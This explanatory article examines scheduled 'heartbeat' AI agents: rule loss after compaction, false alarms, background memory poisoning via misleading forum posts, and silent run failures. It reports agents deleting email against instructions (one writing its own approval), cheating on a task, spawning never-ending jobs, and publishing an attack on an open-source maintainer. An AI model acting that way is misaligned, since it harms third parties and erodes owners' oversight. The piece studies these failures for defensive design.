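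The wide range for GPT-5.4-mini reflects both the compaction prompt and the kind of transcript. With the same prompt, it kept 98% of rules in research sessions and 7% in chats stitched together from many separate conversations. An office inbox also jumps between subjects, so it may be closer to the stitched chats. The models Salle and colleagues tested compacted different numbers of times, so comparisons between them are inexact. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and current models may well keep more rules.

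Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the last one. In the programming task, an average of 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. The office agent's shared session compacts about 13 times in four weeks. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of remaining at the end.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Some agents in the programming task cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain the cheating. Chen's experiment gives better evidence that losing rules causes violations. Across seven models, violations rose from 0% with the full transcript to 30% after compaction. But the summaries were deliberately very short. As Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%,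 and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

Keeping the whole transcript doesn't guarantee obedience either. In a test where gpt-oss-120b could use tools, Wang and colleagues measured how often it complied with six rules in 100,000-token transcripts:

| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Transcript without the rule | 28% |
| Summary of a transcript that contained the rule | 32% |
| Full transcript containing the rule | 73% |
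| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if it had never received the rule. It also ignored the rule about a quarter of the time even when the text was still in a long transcript.

### What keeps a restriction in force

Asking the summarizing model to preserve restrictions helps only a little. Salle and colleagues already asked for constraints that should persist in their compaction prompt. Wang and colleagues added a similar request for the stitched chats, and two open models still kept less than 40% of the rules.

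Storing the rule outside the summary and putting it back each time works much better. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction, but caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software preserved in full. Reinserting the rule after every compaction eliminated violations in all seven models and used about 47 tokens.

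The software first has to recognize which instructions are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting restriction to a separate list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and adding it to the summary raised compliance on multiple-choice tests from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

Saving a rule to memory isn't enough to make an agent follow it. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file. The file stays on disk through compaction, but the rule affects the agent's behavior only if the software loads the file again. When Chen supplied a rule as a memory entry in the conversation and then compacted it, violations rose by 45 points. Software that merges and rewrites stored memories can also remove restrictions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 48 of 49 combinations of model and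 memory system kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use.

The software sends a heartbeat agent instructions at every wake-up, and those instructions can include its rules. If the owner of the office agent adds "ask before deleting", the agent sees that rule every 30 minutes. This is even more important for an isolated session, which never sees a rule that the owner mentioned only in chat. A run that works through a 48-hour backlog may compact its context partway and lose the rules, so the software should also restore them after each compaction.

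A model can break a rule even when it has just read it. Right after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, but the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote its own approval and then deleted email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails. The delete tool had no approval check. If the mailbox software had refused every deletion until the user approved it, the agent couldn't have deleted anything in those 13 continuations or the earlier 30, whether or not its summary included the rule.

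## Do scheduled wake-ups make agents act when nothing needs doing?

A heartbeat agent can do something unneeded simply because the timer woke it, even with all its instructions intact. Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, deleted email after, by her account, losing an instruction. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) put eight language models through a simulated week. Without reminders, the models took 199 actions that weren't due. With a reminder to check for news every 30 simulated minutes, they took 489.

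An agent can fail at a wake-up by missing a task that is due or by acting when nothing is due, which is a false alarm. Waking more often gives it more chances to do either. Suppose a personal assistant wakes 48 times a day and a task is due at only one of those wake-ups. If it catches the task 90% of the time and acts at 5% of the other wake-ups, it averages 0.9 useful actions and 2.35 unneeded ones a day. About 72% of its actions are then unneeded, even though it makes the right decision at about 95% of wake-ups.

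The office agent rarely wakes to an empty inbox. With 12 random arrivals an hour, a 30-minute interval passes with no events 0.25% of the time, or about once in eight days. If the agent woke every five minutes, it would find nothing new 37% of the time, or about 106 times a day. The shorter interval cuts an event's average wait for the next wake-up from 15 minutes to 2.5, but it also gives the agent many more chances to raise a false alarm.

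How sure the agent should be before it acts depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that an action is needed, M the cost of missing it, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting costs (1 − p)F on average and waiting costs pM, so the agent should act when

p > F / (F + M)

If failing to notice a cancelled meeting costs $50 and an unneeded message costs $1, the agent should send the message whenever the probability that the meeting was cancelled exceeds 2%. If wrongly deleting an email costs $500 and wrongly leaving it in place costs $1, the agent should be 99.8% sure that the email should be deleted before deleting it. A general instruction to act more often or less often can't suit both cases.

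### What the default instructions ask for

OpenClaw gives new agents a file of standing instructions. As of July 2026, the *AGENTS.md template* for this file had a section headed "Heartbeats - Be Proactive", which began with the instruction "don't just reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time". But under the heartbeat prompt, the agent should give that reply whenever nothing needs attention. An agent that has already given it 20 times on a quiet day could treat the template as a reason to find something to do.

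Under the template, the agent should also stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent, and whenever the owner is busy or nothing is new. It should ask before it sends an email or does anything else that leaves the machine. However, some of the listed reasons for contacting the owner, such as the agent having been silent for more than eight hours, don't require anything to have happened. The template also seems to contradict itself by allowing the agent to commit and push its own changes without asking, since a push normally sends files to another server.

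OpenClaw's prompts have shifted towards restraint. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the default prompt in January told the agent to consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check up on "your human" during the day. The April prompt told it not to infer or repeat old tasks. The job that replaced the heartbeat is still called "Proactive check", but OpenClaw asks only for changes that need attention in its example of how to edit such a job.

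The surrounding software also affects how easily an agent can stay quiet. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source agent projects but didn't run them. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for AI companions, the model has to output a NO_ACTION marker to stay silent, and the software pushes any other output to the user's phone. A model that decided not to send a message but worded that decision differently would therefore send one anyway. GAIA, an assistant, has a prompt telling the model to end a mistakenly triggered run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. In Sentient, another assistant, code holds back notifications during quiet hours, so the model can't override the limit by misjudging the situation.

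Users sometimes welcome actions they didn't ask for. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. One had mentioned to her agent in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, the agent searched the school's website, and she was moved that it had remembered. Most of the ten regarded their agents as romantic partners, so they may welcome such initiative more than an office manager would.

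### A simulated week

*Prospective memory* is remembering to do something at the right later moment, such as taking medicine at nine o'clock. PM-Bench adapts Virtual Week, a board game that tests this ability in people. The benchmark covers seven days in 80 steps, with 81 scored tasks. At each step, the model reads a short scene, chooses one of three ways to continue it, and may also pick actions from a menu. At one breakfast, the only correct action was to take an antibiotic, but the menu also offered finishing a form and cleaning a mug.

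The scene doesn't always show that a task is due. The model can check a clock, an email account and nine other sources before choosing. Fifteen tasks depend on a source other than the clock. Eleven updates during the week cancel, move or replace earlier tasks.

The main score, set-level F1, compares the actions the model chose at each step with the actions that were due. Over the whole week, TP counts correct actions, FP counts actions that weren't due (false positives), and FN counts due actions that the model didn't choose:

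F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If three tasks are due and the model picks one of them plus a decoy, then TP = 1, FP = 1 and FN = 2, and the score is 2/5, or 40%. A model that never acts scores zero, and a model that picks everything on the menu loses points for false positives.

Liu and Gabriel tested each model in eight set-ups. One had no aids, and another had the model keep a to-do list. Three used a heartbeat, a periodic message that suggested sources to check without revealing whether anything was due. In one of these, the model could switch the heartbeat on or off and choose an interval of 30 or 60 minutes. The last three used a team of models, with either a coordinator or a vote to choose the actions. The table gives averages over the eight models, except for false positives, which are totals:

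| Set-up | F1 | False positives | Clock tasks caught | Tasks caught that needed another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | 60.0% | 199 | 46.4% | 3.3% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 45.3% | 1.7% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 54.7% | 10.0% |
| Fixed, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 55.2% | 10.8% |
| Fixed, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 60.4% | 15.8% |

The 30-minute heartbeat helped models catch tasks that required checking a source other than the clock. They completed 19 of 120 such tasks with the heartbeat and four of 120 without it. But they caught only one of the 16 that depended on email, the office agent's main source of work.

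The pooled F1 scores imply that the fixed 30-minute heartbeat added about 36 correct actions and 290 false alarms over the eight runs, or about eight false alarms for each extra correct action. The optional heartbeat added about 40 correct actions and reduced false alarms by 21. The models made only 97 more checks with the fixed heartbeat than with none, so many of the extra false alarms probably weren't responses to anything they had looked up.

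Checking more often didn't guarantee better decisions either. The teams made 1,661 checks, about 16 times as many as the single models without a heartbeat. Their average F1 was 45.2% when a coordinator chose the actions and 37.2% when they chose by majority vote.

### How much weight PM-Bench can bear

A few models account for much of the difference between the averages. With the optional heartbeat, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Excluding that model, the average gain shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.5. The fixed 30-minute heartbeat lowered the average by 2.2 points, but by only 0.7 if Qwen3-14B is excluded. GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% without a heartbeat, 74.1% with one every 30 minutes and 63.8% with one every 60. If the heartbeats themselves caused its mistakes, it should have scored lower with the more frequent ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may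 be due to chance.

The increase in false positives is harder to dismiss, since the total more than doubled under both fixed schedules. The increase was probably uneven across models. With the 30-minute heartbeat, 63% of a model's chosen actions were due on average, but only about 45% were due when all models' actions were pooled, so a few models must have made a disproportionate share of the mistakes.

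PM-Bench also differs from a real heartbeat in ways that matter here. All the models worked through the same synthetic week, and they were already running when the reminder arrived, whereas a sleeping agent would do nothing without its timer. The week also had about one due task per step, so it provides little evidence about an agent that repeatedly wakes with nothing to do. The menu included unneeded actions, and the prompt included the line "If you are unsure, you may still act", which may have encouraged false alarms.

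Newer models have surpassed all eight. The ordering experiment by Joo, Cheon and Lee offers some evidence about more recent ones, though it didn't test reminders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept placing extra orders while the port was shut, so a current model may avoid needless action on most days but still take it when its inputs keep showing something alarming.

### How small error rates add up

Even a model that rarely acts without cause may do so fairly often if it wakes 48 times a day. If each run has a chance q of an unwarranted act, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such act in n runs is

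1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For illustration, let q be 0.5%:

| Wake interval | Runs per day | Chance of an unwarranted act in a day | In a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8 | 4% | 24% |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 21% | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 76% | Almost certain |

To keep the daily chance at 1% with a 30-minute interval, q would have to be about 0.02%, or one error in 4,800 runs. Such rates are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that q is below even 0.5%, an owner would need to see about 600 runs without an error, which takes 12.5 days.

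An agent's runs are unlikely to be independent, because the same model reads the same instructions each time and often the same transcript. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and woke each about 400 times in a week. Each agent kept the same session and instruction files throughout. An agent with a reticent personality file averaged nine words per post or comment, while one with a talkative file averaged 261. The study didn't measure unwarranted acts, but a badly worded instruction could likewise affect every run.

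Errors can cluster when runs are not independent. Suppose that on one day in 20 a confusing email sits in the inbox, and each run that day has a 10% chance of an unwarranted act. On other days the chance is zero. The average is still 0.5% per run, but the chance of at least one such act on a given day is 5%, down from 21% if runs were independent. An owner might see weeks of good behavior and then about five unwarranted acts in one day.

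One unnecessary action can also make another more likely. If the agent asks a supplier a question it didn't need to ask, the supplier's answer gives a later run something real to handle. The overall rate of unnecessary actions is then higher than a test of isolated runs would show.

### Requests that turned into permanent jobs

Shapira and colleagues tried to trap their OpenClaw agents in endless activity through requests from a researcher who didn't own them. In the first attempt, the researcher asked the agent Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing. Ash checked at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, found nothing new and stopped.

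Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into HEARTBEAT.md and watch the file for staleness, so each check would also change the file. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly warned that this would waste resources and create processes that were hard to stop. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

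In the longest test, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents did this for at least nine days and began designing a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single wake-up in a shared session, but an outsider's ordinary request had led to lasting changes on the owner's server.

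A person gave these agents a task with no end point, and they failed to add one. They didn't invent the work during an empty heartbeat. The agents in that study rarely scheduled work unprompted, so agents seem less likely to act spontaneously than to handle open-ended requests carelessly, at least with the models of early 2026.

It can also be hard to tell from outside whether agents are prompting each other to continue. The researchers designed the tests after an incident in which two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

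A job that nobody remembers to cancel can keep running long after it has served its purpose. If it wakes a model every 30 minutes, it runs 17,520 times a year. At the $0.04 estimated earlier for an isolated run, that costs about $700, and each run could raise a false alarm.

### Letting an agent set its own schedule

An agent that can choose its wake-ups could avoid many of those when nothing needs doing. If a parcel is due on Thursday, the agent can sleep until then instead of checking 48 times a day. Self-triggered control in the heating example uses the same idea. The optional heartbeat's score in PM-Bench offers some support for this approach, but most of the gain came from one small model, and the only choices were 30 minutes, 60 minutes or no heartbeat.

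*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further with agents that search for better solutions to mathematical and programming problems. Its heartbeats prompt an agent to write notes, organize them, or reconsider its approach after several attempts without progress. Agents can also create their own heartbeats, triggered, for example, by elapsed time or a change in score. A single CORAL agent matched or beat three other search methods on all 11 benchmark tasks. Qu and colleagues also tested the system without note-taking or collaboration, but they kept the heartbeat in those tests, so its contribution is unknown.

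False alarms also matter much less in that kind of research than in office work, where each unneeded email an agent sends bothers someone. On one task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, four agents made 596 attempts, and only 54 improved on the best result so far. The other 542 used computing time but did no other harm, because a separate program scored each attempt.

Self-scheduling is risky because each run can create more runs. If each run schedules m further one-off runs on average, and m is below 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − m) runs, including the first. That total is two at m = 0.5 and becomes infinite at m = 1. Recurring jobs can multiply much faster. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each run of a 30-minute job has a 1% chance of creating another permanent job like it. The expected number of jobs then doubles about every 35 hours, so one job becomes about 800 in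 two weeks.

Letting an agent schedule one-off wake-ups is therefore much less risky than letting it create recurring jobs, particularly if each wake-up serves a task with a clear end. Waking the agent less often reduces false alarms but could leave an urgent message unread.

An agent on a fixed schedule can still create work for itself. If an OpenClaw agent adds "keep looking for a cheaper paper supplier" to its job's notes, it will have something to do on every later run. Feng and colleagues found a stronger form of this in pulse, a companion program whose heartbeat offers the model a choice of exploration, creation, outreach or rest. Even when the model chooses rest, the software saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later heartbeats.

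## What happens during wake-ups that the owner does not see?

An agent that reads an email from its owner's colleague overnight may act on a recommendation in that email days later, even if the owner never opened it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain how background reading can change an agent's memory. In the paper's tests of OpenClaw agents, false claims on a forum misled the most easily influenced agent in 61% of runs.

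The owner sees little of this. Even in a shared session, the chat window leaves out tool calls, their results, and any no-action reply. According to OpenClaw's documentation, heartbeat runs didn't create entries in its records of background tasks either.

### From background reading to advice

Zhang and colleagues describe how a false claim that an agent reads at a wake-up later affects an answer or an action. The claim stays in the agent's memory, either in the current session or in a file that later sessions load.

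The same claim is easier to catch when the owner has asked for a web search, because the answer will probably include a reference to check. A claim saved to memory can lose its source, and the agent may later present it as its own knowledge. The claim also doesn't need to contain instructions to the agent, so a filter that looks for hidden commands could miss it.

To test this safely, Zhang and colleagues built MissClaw, a private copy of the Moltbook forum. They used five OpenClaw agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, that differed only in their personality files. Each of nine scenarios contained a misleading post. Three posts recommended versions of real software packages with known security holes, three promoted invented financial services with an undisclosed flaw, and three cited research papers that don't exist. After an agent read a post during a heartbeat, the researchers gave it a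 related task in the same session. A language model judged whether the post had misled the agent, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements.

The agents were more likely to believe a post when all the comments under it agreed, and this mattered more than whether a moderator had written it. When a post had both agreeing comments and a moderator as its author, it misled the agent with the "bold" personality in 61% of runs and the "skeptical" one in 17%. The average across all five personalities was 47%. Letting the agents search the web during the later task lowered the average only to 44%, partly because they didn't always search or believe what they found.

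Next, the researchers tested whether a claim would last beyond the session. They had the agent do some ordinary tasks, asked it to save its memory, and started a new session with a related task. They also repeated the test with the misleading post among 19 harmless ones. These are the results without web search:

| What the user asked the agent to save | One post: saved | One post: misled later | One post in 20: saved | One post in 20: misled later |
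|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| What it had learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Useful findings, after reviewing the whole session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The highest rates, 91% saved and 76% misled, therefore occurred only when the agent had read just the one post and was explicitly asked to review the session. When the post was one of 20, the same request led to 29% saved and 18% misled. Web search helped more here than in the first test, cutting the misled rate from 76% to 42% with one post and from 18% to 11% with 20. Each percentage appears to represent 45 runs, so small differences, such as the drop from 18% to 13% in the fourth column, may be due to chance.

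The agents saved none of the false claims when nobody asked them to save anything. But an owner who never asks may still be at risk, because OpenClaw can, depending on its settings, have a model pick out parts of the session for long-term memory before compaction. The experiments didn't test that step separately. They also used a single small model, and current models may be less likely to accept false claims.

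### What the later fix removes

The tests used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. On 16 February, a developer proposed removing from the transcript any heartbeats that end in a no-action reply. According to the programming blog Arfak, the software records the transcript's length before the run and, if the agent reports nothing, cuts the transcript back to that length.

This helps with quiet wake-ups, but a run that produces an alert stays in the transcript, along with everything the agent read. If the office agent reads five harmless emails, one misleading email and one urgent one, the alert about the urgent email could keep the misleading one in the session. Cutting the transcript also doesn't undo changes to files. If an agent saved a note and then reported nothing, it would still have the note, but its session would no longer show where the note came from.

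Zhang and colleagues argue that the underlying risk remains as long as background runs share the owner's session. OpenClaw's current "Proactive check" still runs in that session by default. The researchers suggest isolated sessions, a record of each memory's source, and stricter checks before an agent uses background material in a sensitive task, but they didn't test any of these.

### The MJ Rathbun incident

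Background activity can also harm people who have nothing to do with the agent. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reports that the agent had submitted a minor performance improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post about his "prejudice". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post also accused him of "gatekeeping".

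In a series of blog posts about the incident, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub records to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The code submission, the attack of about 1,100 words, and a later apology all fell within that period. The agent published the attack eight hours in, so it took at most eight hours to go from submitting code to attacking the person who rejected it.

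The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

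The operator had told the agent to create scheduled jobs "for almost everything" and manage them itself. These jobs checked for mentions, looked for projects to work on, submitted code and answered comments. The agent also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it did report a comment or mention, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

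By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why.

### How much the schedule mattered

The scheduled jobs gave the agent a way to find the rejection and respond to it while its operator was away, but the public records don't show what started the run that wrote the post. An agent that woke whenever somebody commented on its code could have published the same attack, perhaps sooner.

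The lack of supervision probably mattered more. The agent contacted its operator about comments, but the operator kept telling it to handle them alone. Reading the blog was a poor substitute for supervision, since by then a post was already public. Checking the agent once a day might not have helped either, because the dispute developed within eight hours. The operator could have prevented publication by requiring approval for each post, whether or not the agent woke on a schedule.

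The agent's personality file may also have contributed. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator couldn't say when that instruction appeared. OpenClaw's default personality file contains text inviting the agent to edit it, and this agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent could have added the line itself after reading other agents' posts, but there is no way to tell without a dated history of the file. The file also contained an instruction to inform the user of any changes.

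Most of this depends on the word of an anonymous operator who had reason to play down their own role. The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests a missing "not". Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand.

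### Telling scheduled activity from human prompting

Shambaugh treated the steady activity, day and night, as evidence that the agent was acting alone. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, applied a similar idea to a whole social network. An agent that posts at each heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between its posts, while a person who prompts an agent now and then should leave uneven ones. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

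CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

If an agent's posts are 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours apart, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps is about 0.1. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 11.7 hours, the average is still four hours but the CoV is about 1.4. Posts at completely random times would have a CoV of about 1.

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and calculated the CoV for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li classified the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were in between. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

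Li also traced six phenomena that had drawn wide attention, including manifestos against humanity and a religion that agents had supposedly founded. None started with a clearly autonomous account, and Li found strong signs of human involvement in four. These findings are a good reason not to take dramatic posts by agents at face value, but they depend heavily on whether the timing method works.

### The shutdown as a check

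Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted. The content of posts and the details of the owners' accounts didn't match the timing categories either, so Li relied mainly on a shutdown to check the method. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When it returned on 3 February, owners had to set up new login credentials for every agent.

If people were actively prompting the irregular accounts, they should have noticed the restart and reconnected their agents sooner than owners who left their agents to run alone. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

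However, Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and says this happened because heartbeat agents needed no manual setup and returned before human operators did. The two explanations contradict each other, yet Li counts both as support for the method. The length of the shutdown is also unclear, because Li gives it as 44 hours but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

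Even the first result wouldn't show that people wrote or prompted individual posts, because an owner might reconnect an agent within minutes and then leave it alone for a week. The shutdown is better evidence of how closely owners were watching than of who decided what the agents posted.

### Why irregular timing can come from a machine

*Form Without Function* examined Moltbook over a longer period and found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end acted at irregular intervals. They still looked automated, because 26% of the gaps between their actions were shorter than a second, and one account had carried out 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The paper attributes this pattern to automated bursts separated by idle periods.

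Li counted only posts, while the later analysis counted posts and comments together, looked only at the busiest accounts, and classed an account as irregular if its CoV was 0.7 or more. The later result shows that automation can produce very irregular timing, but because of these differences it doesn't show that most of Li's irregular accounts were automated.

A few calculations show how easily this can happen. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and nobody ever prompts it:

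| What the agent does | CoV |
|---|---|
| Posts once at every wake-up | 0 |
| Posts at half of its wake-ups, chosen at random | 0.71 |
| Makes 31 posts, four hours apart except for one 44-hour gap | 1.35 |
| Posts or comments five times at each wake-up, ten seconds apart | 2.0 |

The second figure follows from a general rule. If an agent posts at a random fraction p of its wake-ups, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it has to post at more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous under Li's method. An agent that follows its instructions and stays quiet when it has nothing to add would usually fall into the middle category.

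The third case would count as human-influenced, although the only interruption might be somebody switching off a computer for two days. The Moltbook shutdown would create a similar gap for any agent that posted before and after it, unless the calculation excludes that gap. A longer observation period also allows more time for interruptions. When Li extended the study from ten days to fourteen, the autonomous share fell by 4.7 percentage points because some accounts that had looked regular became irregular.

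Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, also objects that irregular posting doesn't prove human involvement. An agent may run outside its usual schedule because somebody mentioned it, another program triggered it, or it had to retry after reaching a rate limit. It may also stop when a laptop shuts down or its owner runs out of tokens. Lewis accepts that very regular posting around the clock is good evidence of automation.

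One of Lewis's examples is an account called eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Almost half came within five seconds of the previous one. Two comments of more than 700 characters each appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. A person could not have typed them that fast, but could still have told the agent what to write about.

The same limit applies to the Rathbun case. Regular activity through the night suggests that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in those 59 hours. Li's 54% figure is the share of classifiable accounts with irregular timing. Shambaugh cites it as an estimate of how much Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots, but irregular timing is much weaker evidence of human control than that implies.

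If the software records what started each run and which instructions the agent received, the owner doesn't have to guess them from timestamps. Outsiders like Shambaugh rarely have access to such records.

### Runs that fail without anyone noticing

A scheduled run can also fail without the owner noticing. ArgoBox's *What OpenClaw Does at 3am* (2026), a personal journal, describes a Telegram connection that didn't work for weeks because its settings contained placeholder text instead of an access token. The bot kept restarting until the health monitor limited its restarts, after which it appeared "stable". The owner discovered the problem only when trying to use Telegram. The same owner checked a dashboard each morning and took all-green gauges to mean that OpenClaw had handled everything overnight.

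OpenClaw can skip a heartbeat when the delivery address is missing. According to ClawDocs' *Heartbeat Guide*, the software gives "no-route" as the reason, but an owner who doesn't look for it sees the same silence as after a quiet wake-up. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an email check that stopped for more than ten hours was just as easy to miss.

Regular signals can reveal such failures, but which ones they reveal depends on when the software sends them. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* suggests using a script to contact a dashboard every few minutes "to prove the host is alive". The script runs on the same scheduler as the agent's jobs but doesn't call a model, so it would keep reporting success even if the model provider rejected every request from the agent.

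A signal at the start of the agent's own run shows slightly more, because the scheduler must have started that particular job. But the run may still crash, exceed its time limit or fail to open the inbox. All thirteen of ArgoBox's scheduled jobs once started together after a restart and used up the limits of five model providers in ten seconds. If each job had sent a start signal, the restart would have looked successful.

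Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of runs do their work, 1% never start, and 4% start but fail. A run that sends a signal when it starts still has about a 4% chance of failing, hardly better than the 5% chance without any signal. If the software instead sends a signal only after it has recorded completed work, and does so wrongly in 0.2% of runs, the chance of failure after a signal is about 0.2%. An agent that wakes 48 times a day would send start signals for about two failed runs a day, but a false completion signal only about once every ten days.

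The end of a run isn't always a good sign of completed work. If the office agent's mailbox login has expired, the agent might get an error, find no emails and give a no-action reply. The run ends normally even though the agent hasn't checked anything. Different signals therefore catch different failures:

| When the software sends the signal | Failures that would stop the signal | Failures it could miss |
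|---|---|---|
| Every few minutes, from a separate script | The computer or scheduler stops | The model provider rejects the agent's requests |
| When the agent's run starts | The software skips or pauses the job | The run crashes |
| When the run ends | The run crashes or gets stuck | The agent can't open the inbox |
| After the software records that the agent read the inbox and delivered any report | The inbox stays unread or the report isn't delivered | The agent misjudges an email |

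For the last kind of signal, the software should use its own records of the tool calls and delivery, because the model's report that it checked the inbox could be wrong. The signal could also include the number of emails found, handled and still waiting. If it shows zero emails found all morning for an office that normally receives 12 an hour, the owner has a reason to check the login even though every run has finished.

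A separate monitor should also alert the owner when an expected completion signal doesn't arrive. If the agent wakes every 30 minutes and each run is limited to ten minutes, one run could finish just after 10:00 and the next as late as 10:40. The monitor could therefore send an alert after about 40 minutes without a signal. It should run on another machine because a failure that stops the agent could also stop a monitor on the same machine.

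Nous Research's Hermes agent keeps a scheduled run open in its records until it has saved the output and handed it over for delivery. If the computer restarts after the agent has finished but before the handover, the scheduler delivers the saved result without running the agent again. If an interruption occurs during sending, the scheduler leaves the delivery marked as unknown and doesn't retry it automatically. This avoids sending the same message twice, but the owner may never receive it.

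When an interruption stops the agent partway through a job, Hermes pauses the job until the operator reviews it. This prevents the agent from repeating an action it may already have taken, such as a payment. But a single crash can then stop an inbox check indefinitely, so the operator needs an alert about the pause as well as a record of it.

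## How often should an agent check in with a person?

For mistakes that the owner can undo, a simple cost calculation suggests reviewing the office agent's work about once a day. If nobody can undo a mistake, even an hourly review comes too late, so the agent has to ask before it acts. But people are often poor at judging such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which professional testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands mixed in with routine ones.

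### Three separate clocks

An agent's owner can set its wake interval, report interval and review interval separately. The office agent might wake every 30 minutes, send a summary at noon and at five, and have a person review its work once a day. A report can replace a review only if somebody reads it and compares it with what the agent did.

If the owner shortens the wake interval and leaves the review interval alone, more runs go by between reviews. This is what happens over an eight-hour review interval:

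| Wake interval | Runs between reviews | Events between reviews | Chance of at least one unwarranted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 96 | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 96 | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 96 | 38% |

The last column uses the same illustrative 0.5% chance as before of an unwarranted act in each independent run. The number of events stays the same, so an agent that acted only when an event called for it would do about the same amount of unreviewed work at any interval. The extra unreviewed actions come from wake-ups when the agent has little to do and acts anyway.

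Reviewing also takes longer when the agent runs more often. If a person needs half a minute to read the record of one run, 16 runs take eight minutes and 96 take 48 minutes. An owner who switches to a five-minute interval to answer customers faster will either spend six times as long on each review or leave most of the record unread.

### How often to look at a changing process

Engineers studied this question decades ago for people who watch instruments in aircraft and chemical plants. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, start from a result in signal theory. If the fastest variation in a signal has a frequency of w cycles per hour, an observer needs at least 2w regular samples an hour to reconstruct the signal.

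Suppose the fastest swing in the office agent's backlog takes four hours from peak to peak. The owner has to check the backlog at least every two hours to follow it. If the owner checks only once a day, they could find a short backlog every morning and never learn that it grows dangerously long every afternoon.

Each look also takes time, and more precise readings take longer. Let A be the typical size of the signal's variation and E the error the observer can accept. In the theory, one look lasts

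D = K log₂(A/E) + C

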